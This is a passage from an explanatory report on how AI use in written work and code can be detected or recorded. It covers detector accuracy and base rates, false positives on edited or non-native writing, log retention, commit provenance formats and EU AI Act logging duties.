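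Disclosure also affects who bears the blame. Rishniw's demand for a refund relied partly on Deloitte's failure to disclose its use of AI. If Deloitte had declared the AI-completed citations and the department had accepted the report without checking them, the invented book would still have been Deloitte's mistake, but the department would have had a weaker claim to a refund. A judge who knew that an intern had used AI and signed the order anyway could hardly have blamed the intern.

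## Detectors, logs and provenance records as substitutes for disclosure

If nobody discloses AI use, an outsider can examine the finished work for signs of it or look for records the software made. Anyone with a copy of the work can run a detector, but the result is only an estimate. A log can show what happened, but it usually belongs to the user, the employer or the AI provider, and it may not be kept for long.

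### Recognising an agent's commits without its signature

Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, tested whether software can recognise a coding agent's commits without identifying labels. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 GitHub projects and identified the work of five agents by their accounts and commit trailers. They removed those signatures, trained several detectors to separate agent commits from human ones, and tested them on projects excluded from the training data.

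The best detector, which analyses the words in the commit message and the code, reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.859. This means that it gives a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human one about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A maintainer who wants to know whether an agent wrote a particular commit needs a cut-off score, and has to ask how often the commits above it really are an agent's work. Agents had made 5.9% of the test commits. At the chosen cut-off, the detector found 49.7% of them (its recall), but its precision was only 33.2%. For every 1,000 commits, that works out as follows:

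| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent commits | 29 | 30 | 59 |
| Commits labelled human | 59 | 882 | 941 |
| All commits | 88 | 912 | 1,000 |

The detector flags only about 6.3% of the human commits. But there are 16 times as many human commits as agent commits, so it makes two false accusations for each correct one. If s is the share of agent commits, r the recall and f the share of human commits that the detector flags,

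precision = sr / (sr + (1 − s)f)

If agents had made 500 of the 1,000 commits, the same detector would have flagged about 249 of those and 31 of the 500 human commits, a precision of 89%. Its AUC would be 0.859 in both cases, so you can't tell much from a high AUC about how many flags are false.

Some of the apparent false accusations may be correct, because Horikawa and colleagues counted a commit as human if they found no sign of AI. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a mathematics project in which AI wrote all 2,778 commits, but only 28.4% carried any mark of it. In the early stages, the agents ran on developers' computers and committed under the developers' names. The detector's real precision may therefore be higher than 33%, but the commits alone can't show by how much.

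The detectors rely heavily on the length of the commit message. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. When the comparison was limited to commits of similar size from the same project and month, the best detector's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.860 to 0.600.

The detectors also did worse on agents missing from their training data. When the researchers left out Claude Code, the word-based detector's AUC for it was 0.524, barely better than guessing. A detector based on measurements such as message length reached 0.702, but it flagged only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits at the cut-off chosen for the agents it was trained on.

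Even a familiar agent can become harder to recognise. A detector trained in June 2025 had an AUC for Copilot of 0.83 that July, which fell to 0.61 the following May and recovered to 0.78 in August 2026. The detector had not changed, but fewer of Copilot's messages followed their usual template while the AUC was low. A researcher relying on this detector could have mistaken the change for a fall in Copilot use.

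Horikawa and colleagues recommend using scores to decide which commits to review first. Agents produced nearly a third of the 1% of commits that the measurement-based detector scored highest, about five times their overall share. Such scores help a busy reviewer but can't settle a dispute. They describe a case in which the maintainer of a media player rejected a change to 95 files as probably AI-generated, while the contributor said that AI had only autocompleted code. More than 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment, but the available evidence didn't show who was right.

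### How accurate are text detectors?

AI text detectors got a poor reputation early on. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven of them on English-language essays by Chinese students. One flagged nearly 98% of the essays as AI-generated, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), although the detectors rarely flagged native speakers' writing.

The best commercial detectors now produce far fewer false positives. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran two of them, GPTZero and Pangram, on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. Among people who applied before ChatGPT's release, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants and Pangram from 0.3%. The researchers found no sign that the error rate was higher for international applicants.

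In 2025, GPTZero flagged 56% of applicants, although the programme required everyone to certify that they had not used generative AI. If its error rate has stayed at 0.8%, at most eight of the 560 flags per 1,000 applicants are false. The certification was evidently a poor guide to whether these applicants had used AI.

Some other detectors are much worse. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available research detectors on texts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT was released. The share wrongly flagged as AI-written ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. Some of the extremes probably arose because the study used the same cut-off for every detector. It included no commercial products, and one author works for the editing company that supplied the texts. Still, the range shows that results for one detector are a poor guide to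 how another will perform.

Park and colleagues also compared each text with a professionally edited version. Editing raised one detector's false-positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered another's from 16.7% to 7.6%. Paying for help with English may therefore make a writer more or less likely to be falsely flagged, depending on which detector an institution uses.

### Text that AI has edited

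Many disclosure rules treat editing and drafting differently, but detectors have trouble telling them apart. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, had language models polish peer reviews written by people. Pangram classed 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI-written, compared with none of the originals, and GPTZero classed 3.4%, compared with 1% of the originals. NeurIPS 2025 received more than 75,000 reviews. If reviewers had polished all of them with AI, a 3% error rate would mean about 2,250 false accusations.

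*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither flagged any of the originals. After a model rewrote them to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%.

The two studies' results differ partly because of how heavily the AI edited. Karr and colleagues asked for a general rewrite, while Saha and colleagues told the models to preserve the content and structure. Saha and colleagues also counted only texts that the detectors classed as AI, not those classed as mixed. In both studies, a flag correctly indicates that AI changed the wording, but it doesn't show that the author broke a rule, because many journals allow such help and some don't require authors to declare it.

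Detectors can also miss AI text, because some software disguises it. An institution that punishes people based on detector scores may therefore catch authors who used AI openly for editing and miss those who set out to deceive.

### Estimating a share and judging a person

An inaccurate detector can still give a good estimate for a large collection. If it flags a share q of the documents, and its recall r and false-positive rate f are known, the real share of AI documents is

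(q − f) / (r − f)

In the commit example, the detector flagged 8.83% of all commits. Subtracting the false-positive rate of 6.27% and dividing by 43.43% (49.7% minus 6.27%) gives 5.9%, the correct share, although two-thirds of the flags were wrong. The calculation works because the expected number of errors can be subtracted from a total, but it can't identify which flags are wrong.

The result depends on the error rates being right. If the false-positive rate were 5%, the same flags would mean that agents had made 8.6% of the commits. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by estimating false-positive rates from web pages from before 2022, separately for different languages, text lengths and kinds of site. From 5.1 million pages, they estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text.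 Because detectors make errors, the newspaper audit by Russell and colleagues is also stronger evidence about newspapers in general than about any particular article.

Judging one person requires evidence about that person. A plagiarism checker can show the copied passage, but *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that an AI detector can't cite evidence for its verdict, so nobody can check it. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) recommends against basing any decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone. Karr and colleagues would also look at drafts, revision history and the author's own explanation.

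A long document provides more evidence than a short one, but perhaps less than it seems. Saha and colleagues describe how organisers of a NeurIPS 2026 track rejected 178 papers after Pangram flagged large parts of their text and the organisers considered authors' declarations and submission patterns. If errors in different passages were independent, a paper with only AI polishing would be very unlikely to have most of its passages flagged, but an author's style could trigger the same error throughout.

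### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Logs remove the need to guess, if someone has kept them. Under Anthropic's rules, that depends heavily on the type of account. Anthropic's *API and data retention* covers business customers, *Data usage* covers Claude Code, and *How long do you store my data?* covers consumers.

| Record | Where it is | Default period |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers from a company's own software | Anthropic | None for most models, 30 days for the newest |
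| Claude Code transcript | The developer's computer | 30 days |
| Employer's compliance copy of that transcript | Anthropic, on the employer's behalf | Six years |
| Consumer chats, if the user allows training on them | Anthropic | Five years |
| Consumer chats, if the user doesn't | Anthropic | 30 days |

These are only defaults. A company can choose a different period for its compliance copies. Consumers can delete a chat at any time, and Anthropic then removes it from storage within 30 days. A legal hold can require Anthropic to keep data it would otherwise delete.

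In a case like Deloitte Australia's, where the errors came to light within weeks, a compliance copy kept for six years would still exist when they were found. The client would still need the firm's cooperation or a legal order to see it.

Transcripts kept for a long time can expose passwords, clients' secrets, personal information and ideas that the user tried and abandoned. Employers could also use them to monitor staff. People who object to monitoring may switch to a private account, which leaves the employer with no record.

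Legal privilege can also keep prompts from an investigator. A lawyer's prompts may count as protected work product, so an order to save them, such as Judge Kang's in California, does not decide who may read them. Clients who consult a chatbot on their own may have less protection. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, partly because Claude is not a lawyer.

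### Linking code to the session that produced it

Most logs are separate from the work they describe. A provenance record connects the two by showing which tool and model version produced each part. Investigators looking into a security flaw can use it to answer several of their questions without relying on anyone's memory of the session.

GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced in March that each commit by Copilot's cloud agent now names the person who assigned the task and includes a trailer with a permanent link to the session's full log. A developer can delete this trailer, like any other.

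Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft format that any coding tool could use. A record can list the lines that AI wrote, the tool, the exact model version and the address of the conversation. It can also include a fingerprint of the code, which helps to find the lines if someone moves them. A model name in the record would restore the detail that the Linux kernel dropped from its disclosure tag.

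The format requires only line numbers and a few identifying details, so a valid record can omit both the model and the conversation. It doesn't specify where to store records or what should happen to them when developers combine or rewrite commits, which is when existing labels often disappear.

The Git AI project calls detection of AI code "an anti-pattern". Its tool has agents report the lines they write and stores authorship in Git notes, which are attached to a commit but separate from its message. The notes point to transcripts on the developer's computer, in Git AI's cloud or on the team's own server. This keeps private conversations out of the public code, but an outsider with a copy of the repository may find a pointer to a transcript they can't open.

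A link to a single prompt may not explain much, because developers often discuss a plan at length and then type something like "go ahead". *Tracybot* (Albu, Araújo Veras Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that groups the final instruction with the planning that led to it. The tool still attributes code to AI after a developer makes small changes, but not after a major rewrite. Some of the 24 people who evaluated it from screenshots found a choice between "human" and "AI" too simple for code that both had shaped. Some also worried that companies would use the records to monitor developers.

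Summaries can lose important information too. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) linked session logs to commits and used AI to write readable versions of the logs, but these versions shortened or obscured some of the agent's decisions. An investigator would need the original log, which is also the version most likely to contain private material.

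### What the EU requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

High-risk systems include AI used for purposes such as recruitment, marking exams, assessing credit and helping judges apply the law, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The duties for the listed purposes were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed that year, known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed them until 2 December 2027. The amendments set a later date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

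Ordinary help with writing and coding mostly falls outside these duties because the classification depends on what a system is for. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk when a scientist uses it to polish a paper or a lawyer uses it to draft a brief. A research tool designed for judges may be high-risk, while a similar tool for lawyers usually isn't. If a programmer builds recruitment software with a coding agent, the Act requires logs of the software's operation but not of the coding session.

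Where the duties do apply, the logs are mainly for monitoring risks. The Act doesn't generally require a full copy of every prompt, and it gives regulators, not readers, a right to request the logs. Article 50 separately requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can read, but it exempts tools that only assist with standard editing.

### What a log and a personal statement can each show

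| Question | Automatic record | Personal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone use AI? | Yes, if they used a connected tool | Yes, if the author remembers and is honest |
| What did AI do? | The prompts, the output and sometimes the exact lines | The author's description, often one sentence |
| Did anyone check the result? | Tests, corrections and approvals | What the author claims to have checked |
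| Who is responsible? | The account that ran the tool | The person who accepts responsibility |

An automatic record is usually better evidence of what AI did than an author's disclosure. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* describes an experiment in which people who had worked with AI often couldn't say a week later whether they or the AI had come up with an idea or written a sentence. They made the most mistakes when both had contributed. An author who writes a disclosure months after starting a paper may therefore get it wrong despite trying to be accurate.

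However, a missing record doesn't prove that no AI was used. Tracybot, for example, traces only code from the agents it supports. If a developer copies a function from a chatbot in a web browser, the record may attribute it to the developer. A developer's own statement can cover AI use in any tool, including a conversation that shaped the design but produced no code.

Neither a log nor an author's disclosure gives complete evidence that work was checked. A log can show that a developer ran tests and corrected mistakes before committing the code, which the finished version wouldn't show, but it can't establish that someone who clicked "accept" understood the code. Authors can explain what they checked and why they trusted the result, but an outsider has to take their word for it unless drafts or test results support it.

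Responsibility requires a person to accept it. The scientific software project treats whoever directs the work as its author, no matter how much of the code AI wrote. A log can show which account the instructions came from, but several people may share an account, and the person who typed the prompt may not be the one who approved the result.

A tool could combine the two by drafting a disclosure from its log for the author to correct and sign. DAISY's trial with 31 researchers gives this some support, although its form used their answers, not logs. Statements written with the form were more complete and 127 characters longer on average, and the researchers preferred generated text that they could edit. If the draft came from a log, authors would not have to reconstruct which model they had used, but they would still have to add any AI use outside the tool and explain what they had checked.
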